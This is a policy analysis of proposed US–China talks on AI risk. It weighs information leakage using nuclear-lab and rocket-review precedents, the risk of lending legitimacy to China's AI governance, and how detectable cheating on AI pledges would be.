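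China sharply cut back military contact after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after the 2001 collision, after a 2010 arms sale to Taiwan and after Pelosi's visit in 2022. That is four breaks in the 28 years since 1998, or one every seven years. If breaks came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a four-year presidential term would be 1 − e^(−4/7), or about 43%. Counting the balloon incident and the nuclear suspension, for a total of six breaks, raises the chance to about 58%. These estimates are rough because breaks are not really random, and a quiet period over Taiwan would lower the odds. But anyone setting up an AI channel should plan for a suspension that lasts a year or more.

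The table is a much less reliable guide to what talks prevent. Newspapers around the world reported within days that China had declined Austin's call, but if an email about two satellites prevented a collision, hardly anyone outside the two agencies would have heard of it. Failed dialogues are therefore easier to find than crises that talks prevented, so the table probably makes talks look worse than they are.

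Some of the evidence is biased in favor of the dialogues, because former participants and Chinese state media supplied many of the success stories. Comparing years with and without talks doesn't establish whether the talks helped, either. Jasper cites the period after 2017 as a sign of what happens when dialogue stops, but a trade war and a pandemic also hurt relations in those years.

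## What each side could learn from the other, and what could leak

Earlier US–China dialogues did best when specialists worked together on narrow technical problems. Such work is useful because specialists go into detail, but in AI risk talks one government would want to keep some of those details from the other.

Four kinds of information could pass between the two sides. Safety methods make a model less dangerous, or show how dangerous it is. Capability knowledge covers how to build stronger models and how strong a country's unreleased models are. Intelligence about weaknesses shows a rival where an attack would succeed, for example which water companies depend on fragile software. Negotiating limits are the least a government would accept and the most it would give up.

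Some lessons carry almost no risk. American officials could ask how China runs its labelling system for AI-generated content or enforces its rules for companion chatbots, experience that Sheehan considers worth studying. Chinese regulators could ask what American states have learned from their own AI laws. The rules are public, so officials would mostly be sharing how they work in practice.

Technical safety is harder because talking about methods can give away the other three kinds of information. American researchers have worked on the dangers of frontier models for longer, but China is catching up, so each country may soon have methods that the other wants. China's monthly output of papers on the subject rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI research cited in a column reposted by Jewish World Review.

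### How information escapes

A safety method can also make a model stronger. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. This makes the model easier to control, but also more useful for almost all purposes, including military ones.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to use techniques that draw out its best performance, and those techniques also help anyone who wants to use the ability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks. Testers use this technique, and some developers have built it into their products.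 A developer trying to create a dangerous ability could also use test scores to measure progress.

Even the existence of a test can be revealing. If a Chinese delegate mentions that a company has started checking whether its model can help design pathogens, Americans may conclude that the model is close to doing so. Guest and Williams add that a sudden increase in precautions can create the same impression, rightly or wrongly.

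A list of feared incidents can reveal a country's weaknesses. Each government might name the ten AI incidents that worry it most, so that they can agree on what the incident channel should cover. If four of the American examples involve water treatment and none involves banks, Chinese intelligence officers will know to look at water treatment first.

Questions also reveal information. An American who asks about the testing of a particular unreleased Chinese model shows that US intelligence knows about it, and Beijing may start looking for the source. Questions can reveal negotiating limits too. If American delegates ask three times whether China could answer a warning within 24 hours, the Chinese can guess that Washington would settle for 24 hours.

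Disclosure is not always harmful, and governments sometimes reveal their strength on purpose to reduce fear of a surprise attack or make arms control possible. Guest and Williams also compare two mathematical models of a technology race that differ on the effect of knowing a rival's progress. In the earlier model, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous, while in the later one this happens only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Neither result is a strong reason to hide or reveal anything, because both models treat developers as perfectly consistent decision-makers.

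### Sorting topics by risk

Bucknall and colleagues examine four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could advance the world's most capable AI, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then assess four areas of work against these risks. They find that rivals can work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols (agreed procedures and standards) than on shared research infrastructure or model evaluations, but the difference is one of degree. Verification can still expose sensitive information, since inspectors who check a data centre's computing power might also see its security systems. Some evaluations, such as testing whether a model produces biased content, give away little.

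The study ranks areas by risk and leaves their benefits for later research, so a topic could rank as low-risk and still not be worth discussing. Sheehan's rule of thumb, 25% more safety for 2% more capability, accounts for benefits, but nobody can yet measure either percentage. A model that refuses 25% more dangerous requests is not 25% safer if it still answers the worst ones. The capability gain also depends on who receives the technique. One that adds 2% to an American model's capability might add 10% to a Chinese model's if its developers had nothing like it.

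The rule also misses some leaks, such as a list of feared incidents, which can help an attacker without making any model more capable. Officials therefore need both approaches, with rough judgements instead of percentages. If a developer who cared nothing about safety would want a technique, it probably adds a good deal to capability.

Two topics show how the sorting works.

| | Incident reporting format | Tests for biological misuse |
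|---|---|---|
| Could it make AI more capable? | Hardly | Yes, by giving developers a score to aim for |
| Could it help a rival catch up? | Hardly | Yes, if testers explain how they get a model's best performance |
| Could it expose other secrets? | A blank form, no; a completed one, possibly | Yes, because good tests draw on sensitive knowledge of biological weapons |
| Could it give a rival an opening to do harm? | A little, through definitions worded to suit one side | Yes, if outside testers get special access to a model |
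| How much safety could it add? | Moderate: faster and clearer warnings | Large, if it stops the release of a dangerous model |

The reporting format is a good early topic, because the incident channel needs one and officials can draft it without describing any real system. It would also suit the narrow, regular dialogue on AI risks and incidents that Godek and Elmgren recommend in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The main risk of a leak comes from the examples officials use to test the format. They can avoid it by using invented incidents or ones that newspapers have already covered.

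Biological tests are more difficult because the risk and the possible benefit are both large. Singer suggests discussing how to organise "red teams", the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. Singer would withhold any specialist biological knowledge and the prompts these teams use to extract sensitive data. The two sides could discuss when to test a model, what kinds of experts to involve and who has the authority to delay a release, while each keeps its test questions secret.

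A Chinese developer that hears only an outline is less likely to find a fault it would have missed on its own. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of a possible way around this, in which one party can test a model without revealing the test data. But the other side would learn something about the model's abilities even from a bare pass or fail.

Refusing to share has downsides too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In the early 1980s Chinese weapons scientists asked for the same help, but the US Department of Energy refused, saying the nuclear non-proliferation treaty forbade it. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security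 Cooperation*, recalls telling the department in 1994 that China might since have got help from Russia. If it did, the refusal only delayed the transfer and left Chinese weapons less secure in the meantime.

### The nuclear laboratory exchange

The closest precedent for a technical exchange on AI safety is the regular contact that the State Department approved in July 1994 between scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped start the exchange. The scientists worked on guarding nuclear material, controlling exports and checking compliance with arms agreements.

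Washington supervised the work closely. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes an oversight group with officials from six government bodies, including the State and Defense Departments. The programme sent no money to China, and each side was expected to contribute. In the summer of 1998, the scientists held a joint demonstration near Beijing, combining Chinese measuring equipment with American sensors, alarms and accounting software to protect nuclear material.

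By then the exchange was in political trouble. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. A House select committee led by Christopher Cox later investigated and reported in *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999) that China had stolen secrets about all the most advanced American thermonuclear warheads, partly through "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists. The exchange stopped that year.

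Marco Di Capua, who worked on arms control at the Livermore laboratory, replied that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the beginning and taken steps to manage it. In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) complains that the committee ignored those steps. Livermore was one of the accused laboratories, so he had an obvious interest in defending the programme.

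A more independent expert panel, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, confirmed to the head of US intelligence that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel warned against abandoning scientific contacts, which could improve nuclear safety. Hecker, who is also not neutral, writes that nobody has proved the spying allegations against Los Alamos.

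The dates also rule out the workshops and joint projects as the source of the W-88 information. The informant appeared in 1995, while the workshops began in 1996 and the joint projects in 1997. But Chinese weapons scientists had visited American laboratories since at least the 1980s, so the public record doesn't rule out a leak through an earlier visit.

The allegations did lasting damage, whether or not they were true. China cut off contact with the laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker learned that the Cox report had humiliated Chinese scientists, because even their friends and relatives believed they had copied American designs. Cooperation on civilian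 nuclear security resumed, including better protection for radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the exchange between weapons laboratories never recovered.

### The rocket reviews

In the rocket cases, American companies gave away useful knowledge without handing over a design. On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed 22 seconds into its flight and destroyed a nearby village. Chinese engineers blamed a broken wire in the guidance system. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover more launches, so the Chinese launch company asked a Loral executive to lead one. Engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker, also took part.

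The reviewers noticed that the broken wire did not explain all the flight data. They named two other possible causes and recommended testing all three. Chinese engineers ran the tests, ruled out their own explanation and found the fault in one of the places the reviewers had named. Loral had sent the review to Beijing without showing it to the US government.

American agencies disagreed about the harm. The CIA found no significant missile technology in the report. Defense Department analysts thought the advice would probably make Chinese missiles more reliable, since engineers can use similar guidance systems and methods for rockets and missiles. A later team from several agencies worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western experts diagnose a failure.

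Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. It could spend about $6 million of this on better export controls, according to the U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002). Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million over the 1996 crash and an earlier one in 1995, according to a government statement carried by SpaceNews.

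The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, notes that China then reported 28 successful launches in a row. The review may have contributed, but Chinese engineers also made dozens of other corrections, and Loral denied that its advice had led to any of them.

Sheehan's rule would be little help here, because the reliability that keeps a rocket from falling on a village also makes a missile more dangerous to its target. Some AI safety methods pose the same problem, especially those that make a model follow instructions more dependably.

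### What Washington could find out, and what Beijing has to fear

Talks can also give a government information it wouldn't otherwise get. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that Washington learns from them where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. Without them, Chu said, Americans would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the remarks and describes them as part of a wider view among former officials.

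The nuclear laboratories provide several examples, though Chu's quoted remarks include none. In March 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that China would sign the treaty banning nuclear tests after a few more tests of its own. China signed in 1996. Hecker and his colleagues also concluded from their contacts that Chinese warheads apparently lacked some of the design features that prevent accidental nuclear explosions. According to Prindle, the US embassy valued a 1997 workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work.

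The hosts still controlled what their visitors learned. While Hecker was touring Chinese weapons facilities in October 1994, China carried out a nuclear test elsewhere without his knowledge. American officials in AI talks might likewise learn which dangers worry their counterparts and how seriously they test for them, but little about a Chinese laboratory's best unreleased model.

Beijing also has good reason to worry about what technical exchanges could reveal. When Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s, he took home rock samples with his hosts' permission. Los Alamos scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion. In 1996 the institute that had run China's tests declined a joint study of mining blasts because, Prindle reports, it feared revealing data that outsiders could use to work out the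 power of past nuclear tests.

The equivalent secret in AI may be a company's access to chips. A Chinese official who explains how a company tests its models might reveal how much computing power the company has, or that it rents some abroad. American export control officials could use that information to close a gap in their rules. Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities would not reassure officials who already suspect that "AI safety" is another name for holding China back, the concern raised in the Jewish World Review column.

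The two governments therefore have different things to protect. Beijing has little to hide about its open-weight models but more about its hardware, while Washington has to protect closed models and the methods behind them. A topic that looks harmless to one delegation may be the most sensitive for the other, so each should be free to decline a question without explaining why.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is a script that the relevant agencies clear before each session. It should cover the questions delegates may ask as well as what they may say, since questions can reveal intelligence and negotiating limits. The nearest precedent is the oversight group for the laboratory exchange, but Hecker found the controls "stifling" and says they prevented the American scientists from following up on the relationships they had built with Chinese weapons researchers. A script for AI talks should leave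 technical experts some room to pursue an unexpected safety problem, perhaps by letting them ask for clearance during a break.

Developers should review the script too. Singer wants the US government to work closely with frontier companies so that officials don't accidentally reveal trade secrets or national security information. Companies know which details would help a competitor, but they may also want to hide an embarrassing failure. A government official should have the final say, because Loral's handling of the rocket review shows the risk of leaving the decision to companies.

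It also makes sense to start with published research. Guest and Williams expect discussing it to add little risk, because a rival can read it anyway. Much of this exchange already happens without officials. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country.

Published material is not automatically safe to discuss. Loral told its reviewers that they could freely use public information, which was wrong under American export rules. An expert who identifies which public paper solves a problem gives help that the paper alone does not. Delegates need clearance for their commentary as well as for the documents. If an unpublished finding could prevent a serious accident, they can ask to share that finding on its own.

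Finally, each government should record what it told the other side and what it learned. The Cox committee complained that Washington had never properly weighed the risks of its laboratory exchanges against the benefits, and the Jeremiah panel called for an assessment of the same contacts. If a member of Congress later alleges that AI talks helped China build a better model, American officials will need to show what their delegates said, using records made at the time, because few people would believe records begun after the accusation.

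## Whether talks lend legitimacy to Beijing's model of AI governance

American delegates could keep every secret and still give Beijing something by turning up. Critics of the talks fear that they make China's way of governing AI look more acceptable. This objection combines three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Talks raise Beijing's status, because Washington treats it as a co-author of the rules for AI.
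2. Joint statements spread Chinese terms such as "secure and controllable", and Beijing then decides what they mean.
3. Talks help Beijing persuade other countries to adopt censorship and state control along with safety rules.

### What the Chinese model contains

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. Rules in force since August 2023 also require the chatbot's answers to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard first published in February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. Eight concern those values, including content that could undermine state power or national unity. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers have to be acceptable. Since September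 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

The same test therefore serves both political control and consumer protection, but another country could separate them. It could copy the labels, or require tests for hacking ability, without checking what a model says about the government.

Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Asia Times. A year earlier it had proposed a world AI organisation. Many governments have a practical reason to be interested in partnering with Beijing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that Chinese open models perform well at little or no cost, and predicts that Chinese software tools and cloud services will spread with them.

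### Whether talks raise Beijing's status

Chinese officials and scholars use the talks to claim status. In May a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the "two leading AI powers" should work together to improve AI governance for the whole international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Fudan researchers wrote that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer for the first time, even though in the interviews they were discussing, Bessent said the United States could talk because "we are in the lead" and called the Chinese "substantially behind us". American officials evidently can't prevent this reading by saying that China is behind.

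The September agreement itself gives Beijing less, since it provides for an exchange of views and an incident channel but includes no promise to write rules together.

Recognition from Washington also probably adds little to the status China gets from its technology. The two governments held no formal AI talks between May 2024 and May 2026, yet Chinese models still gained users and narrowed the gap with American ones. In a July commentary, Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, said China would earn "the standing it deserves" in setting AI's rules by keeping to its own path of development. The commentary did not mention American approval as a condition.

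Soviet leaders cared more about American approval than Xi Jinping does. In ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* (2026), the historian Sergey Radchenko says they wanted American recognition because they had few sources of legitimacy at home. After Richard Nixon said in a 1972 toast in China that the world's future lay in American and Chinese hands, Leonid Brezhnev complained to Henry Kissinger that it was supposed to be in American and Soviet hands. Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst, thinks recognition matters only slightly to Xi, who went almost ten years without hosting an American president and became more powerful. Kevin Xu, another ChinaTalk guest, gives it more weight because China's economy is weak and a successful visit helps Xi make his case at home.

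Arms talks did not oblige Washington to approve of Soviet rule. In March 1983, while American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Geneva about missiles in Europe, Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". But the comparison with AI is imperfect. Negotiators could count missiles without discussing how Moscow governed, whereas a conversation about testing chatbots is partly about how Beijing governs, because China's tests include political questions. An American who praises China's testing system is also praising those questions.

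The ChinaTalk guests object mostly to the pageantry in Beijing, where American officials gazed at the ceilings and the White House then circulated the footage. Radchenko calls the display of admiration "over the top". Engineers comparing tests in a conference room would give Beijing far less to broadcast.

### Shared words with different meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A decade ago, Chinese technology rules for banks called for "secure and controllable" equipment, and foreign suppliers feared this meant Chinese equipment. If a statement on AI used that phrase, an American might take it to mean a system that its operators can control, while a Chinese ministry could use it to justify replacing foreign chips or controlling a model's output.

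The AI passages that the two governments published in September avoid the phrase. Their real dispute over wording is about the name for the whole relationship. In May both adopted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which the White House linked to "fairness and reciprocity" and to new trade bodies. Liu shows that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave this name a much wider meaning, which included keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's "core interests" and upholding three older joint communiqués, largely about Taiwan. Liu says that in Washington "strategic stability" often means just reducing risk between rivals.

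Junmin Wang, a sociologist, notes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) that the US government had adopted the term "strategic stability" in February. Beijing took up a term that Americans were already using and defined it in its own way, so Washington had not simply accepted a Chinese slogan.

In September the formula grew to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Wang Yi then defined all three words for reporters, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). "Respect" covers each country's choice of social system and development path, and "fairness" includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". The White House had been using "fairness"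 in connection with trade since May, but Wang's definition would rule out Trump's declared aim of keeping the American lead in AI.

The definition has not yet changed what Washington does. The Commerce Department moved to tighten the chip controls again in November. But Beijing keeps building on the formula. According to Xinhua's English-language report, Xi said in Shenzhen that the international community had welcomed it, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for it.

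Something similar happened in June 2013, when Xi met Barack Obama in California and proposed "a new type of great power relations", meaning no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect and "win-win" cooperation. On 20 November, Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, said Washington wanted to "operationalize" such a model. Three days later China declared an air defence zone over islands that Japan administers. Rice's statement did not stop Washington from acting against Beijing's wishes. American bombers flew through the zone within days without giving the notice Beijing demanded, and in 2015 Obama approved a large arms sale to Taiwan.

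Officials in Tokyo and elsewhere wondered whether "mutual respect" meant American deference to China's territorial claims. American officials gradually stopped using the phrase, while Xi kept using it and could suggest that Washington had gone back on its word. The present formula could be harder to drop, because an action plan would give Chinese officials a document to cite, not just a speech.

Agreeing to a term doesn't always spread it, though. Two months after the leaders supposedly settled on "super intelligence", only Trump uses the term in Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi says "artificial intelligence". Beijing quoted Trump's term accurately without adopting it, and Washington could do the same with "secure and controllable".

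### Whether other countries copy China because Washington talks to it

There is no known case of a third country changing its AI rules because American and Chinese officials met. Vietnam is a useful test because it is a one-party state that might find the Chinese model attractive. Its 2018 cybersecurity law, passed when the United States and China had no AI dialogue, resembled China's in requiring local data storage and the removal of content the state objects to. Its AI law of December 2025, passed after the Geneva meeting, sorts systems by risk in a way closer to the European Union's law than to China's.

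Britain held a dialogue on AI with China in May 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) and has not since required chatbots to pass a political test. The head of the ministry's arms control department co-chaired the dialogue.

Two countries are a small sample, and the autumn talks are too recent to have influenced much legislation. A government encouraged by them might not say so. Stronger evidence would be a draft law with political content rules in one of the 28 partner countries, and officials there citing the US–China dialogue to defend it.

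Chinese AI products are more likely than talks with the United States to spread China's content rules abroad. If a school outside China uses a Chinese model that avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, its pupils encounter Chinese censorship whether or not Bessent and He Lifeng hold talks. Developers can retrain an open-weight model to answer such questions, but many users will use it unmodified.

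Of the three claims, the one about other countries describes the greatest potential harm but has the least evidence. The claim about vocabulary has the most evidence, but American officials have some control over wording.

### What Beijing gains if Washington stays away

Refusing to talk would leave Beijing free to present itself as the responsible power. It can already point to the AI rules it has in force and the partnerships it offers, and it could add that the United States would not even discuss the danger.

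But talks alone don't solve that problem. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The contrast favoured Xi even though the SI Dialogue already existed. Washington competes better when it brings a proposal, as it did in September with the incident alert system.

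Beijing also has security reasons to want the talks, apart from the prestige they offer. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials first suspected that the concern over Mythos was American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. She says they later began to worry that American companies would hold powerful hacking tools that China lacked, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. A government with that fear has reason to want an incident channel even if the meetings get no publicity.

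### The opposite worry

Chinese critics fear that the talks will legitimise American dominance. In May Bessent said that Washington would "put in U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan researchers took this to mean that Washington wants to set global norms through the dialogue. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, says Washington is using the talks to push rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations. Chen says China wants only a fairer voice, but this is a charitable description, since China was signing up partners of its own that same month.

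There is about as little evidence for this worry as for its American counterpart. Beijing is not known to have adopted any American rule because of the dialogue, and the United States has few federal AI rules for it to adopt.

The talks may also make the AI race look respectable. When Trump confirmed in July that he would discuss AI with Xi, he said that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". Xiao argues in *China US launch AI dialogue* that describing AI as a race weakens the incentive to make it safe and increases mistrust. If two governments that see AI as a race announce that their rivalry is "stable", people elsewhere may conclude that the danger is under control. Liu asks whether "strategic stability" will restrain the rivalry or conceal it. For AI, that depends on whether the dialogue leads either country to test more carefully, and neither has yet shown that it has done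 so.

### Wording that limits the cost

The simplest precaution against legitimizing Beijing's model is to negotiate less text. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices with no negotiation. Delegates who only compare methods don't need a shared doctrine, so they have less wording to dispute.

When officials publish an account of talks, they can describe the exchange without endorsing the other side's system. After the Geneva meeting, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the two sides had exchanged views on their "respective approaches" to AI safety. It also noted American concern about the misuse of AI, including by China.

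Some phrases need more care than others:

| Risky wording | How someone could use it | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The two countries will lead AI governance" | To claim authority over countries that were not there | "The two sides described their respective approaches" |
| "Secure and controllable AI" | To justify political censorship or a ban on foreign technology | "AI systems that their operators can shut down" |
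| "The United States welcomes China's testing system" | As praise for its political tests | "The two sides compared ways of testing for hacking ability" |
| "US best practices for the world" | As proof that Washington wants to write everyone's rules | "Each side may use any method it finds helpful" |

When a broad term is unavoidable, each government should publish its own definition on the same day, in both languages. In September Wang Yi explained "respect, fairness and reciprocity" at length, while the White House left "respect" out of the title of *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). That omission did not explain what Washington understood by the word. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) had recommended defining stability as the absence of coercive Chinese behaviour. Beijing would never have agreed to that definition, but Washington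 could have published it anyway, and reporters would then have had two definitions to quote.

Washington could also state what the dialogue leaves out, as Kratsios did in September when he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". It would be more useful to state that the talks do not cover political speech and that neither government endorses the other's laws. Chinese officials might accept the point about laws, since they don't want to endorse American law either. If they refused the point about political speech, Washington could include it in its own statement.

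## Cheating and complacency after a pledge

Careful wording can keep a joint statement from endorsing Beijing's laws, but it can't make either government keep a promise. Suppose the two countries each promised not to release any model above an agreed level of hacking skill. A Chinese company might cheat by releasing one anyway, with officials' quiet approval. Even if both countries kept the promise, American water companies might become complacent, believing the danger had passed, and put off repairs to their software. Inspections in China would not fix that complacency.

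### When cheating pays

A government that is thinking of breaking a promise has to weigh three quantities. *G* is what it gains if nobody finds out, *L* is its net loss if the other side does find out, and *p* is the probability that the other side finds out. On average, cheating earns (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. It fails to pay when that is less than zero, which means that *G* < *p*(*G* + *L*), or

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

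With *G* = 10 and *L* = 15, the threshold is 10/25, or 0.4. Cheating brings an average gain of 2.5 if the chance of detection is 0.3, and an average loss of 2.5 if it is 0.5.

The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If a secret breach would bring a military lead worth 60 instead of 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.8. Weaker punishment also raises the threshold. With *G* at 10 and *L* at only 5, it is two thirds.

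*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) states that punishment must hurt the cheater at least as much as cheating could help. A punishment equal to the gain is enough when detection is certain. In an example where cheating gains 10 and the chance of detection is only 0.4, the punishment has to take away 25, which leaves the cheater 15 worse off overall if caught.

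Late detection is a particular problem with AI because researchers can't forget how they trained a forbidden model, whereas a country can scrap a forbidden missile. If the cheater keeps benefits worth 6 after the other side finds out, its net loss falls from 15 to 9 and the threshold rises to about 0.53.

The formula assumes that a breach is deliberate. A "managerial" school of scholars holds that states mostly break agreements because the terms are ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or circumstances change. Downs and his co-authors think this underrates self-interest. But a government could easily breach an AI agreement unintentionally, since a company might cross an agreed line without telling it. Officials would therefore need a way to ask questions before making accusations.

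### Why the chance of detection is low for AI

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published *AI Dialogue with China*, a warning about AI agreements, shortly before the May summit. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count does not reliably track its capability and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

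Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because a large training run needs many of them in buildings that use a lot of power. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted chatbot, and small models can now match much larger ones on some tests. A developer can also keep a finished model secret, and may not know what it can do until someone tests it.

Closer monitoring produces false alarms as well as detections. Suppose monitors flag 60% of the training runs that break a pledge, but also 10% of those that comply. If 10 runs out of 100 break the pledge, the monitors flag 6 of those and 9 compliant runs, so most of the alarms are false. A government that imposed a penalty after every alarm would often punish compliance, but waiting for proof would give a cheater more time to benefit.

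Cold War accusations had the same problem. The Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of breaking arms agreements, but a 1988 report found all but one of the charges inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

The current dispute over distillation shows that even good evidence may not settle an accusation. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing called the accusation "groundless". American companies can study suspicious accounts on their own servers, but those records are unlikely to show what officials in Beijing knew. A pledge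 that the Chinese government would not support distillation would therefore be harder to check than a pledge that Chinese companies would not do it.

Other pledges also differ a good deal in how easily the other side could check them:

| Pledge | How the other side could check | Main way to cheat | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules for testing models | Read them | Leave them unenforced | Easy, except for enforcement |
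| Release no open-weight model above an agreed hacking skill | Download the model and test it | Hide an ability that users can unlock later | Fairly easy |
| Warn of serious incidents | Compare warnings with incidents that come to light later | Stay silent about incidents with no visible effects abroad | Moderate |
| Limit the computing power used in training | Count chips, watch power use and inspect data centres | Rent chips abroad or divide the work among sites | Hard |
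| Keep humans in military decisions | Inspect weapons software | Change the software after the inspection | Very hard |
| Build no model with a given ability | Inspect unreleased models | Keep the model secret | Very hard |

Bunn (1990) points out in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that specific numerical limits make it easier to confirm that the other side has kept its promises. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent describes it, sets no numerical limits and concerns systems that both armed forces hide, so the chance of detecting a breach is close to zero.

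Such a promise can still hold without any way to detect violations if neither side wants to break it, which is the case when *G* is zero or less. That may be true of nuclear weapons, since few leaders would want a machine to decide whether to use them. McGuire calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI.

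### Two treaties as warnings

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built as it liked. The R Street Institute says the other signatories discovered that they had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

Its other case is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The think tank considers this worse than Japan's open exit, because the countries that kept the convention did not see the breach coming.

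The naval case is less clear-cut than this account suggests. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that several parties cheated while the treaty was in force. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, as did an Italian cruiser. The treaty allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. Both *p* and *L* were low, even though tonnage is the R Street Institute's example of something countable.

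Both the treaty and small budgets held back the US Navy. Years of low spending had left it below the treaty limits, so in March 1934 Congress passed a law authorising it to build up to them.

The biological case is a better warning about secrecy, since the convention provided for no routine inspections. But the United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. An anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 also led Washington to suspect a breach, though Moscow did not admit it until 1992.

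Neither treaty closely resembles the SI Dialogue, which sets no limits that a government could secretly break to gain an edge. The R Street Institute accepts this and supports continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but it fears that such talks could drift into enforceable limits.

A promise without legal force can sometimes restrain a country. The US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, but the United States has followed its terms anyway. Dodge (2026), who writes for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, complains about this in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* and argues that the United States tends to obey even the "spirit" of agreements that its adversaries ignore. But the test ban is weak evidence that such restraint puts the United States at a disadvantage, because it had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests by the time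 it stopped and had less to learn from new ones than its rivals did.

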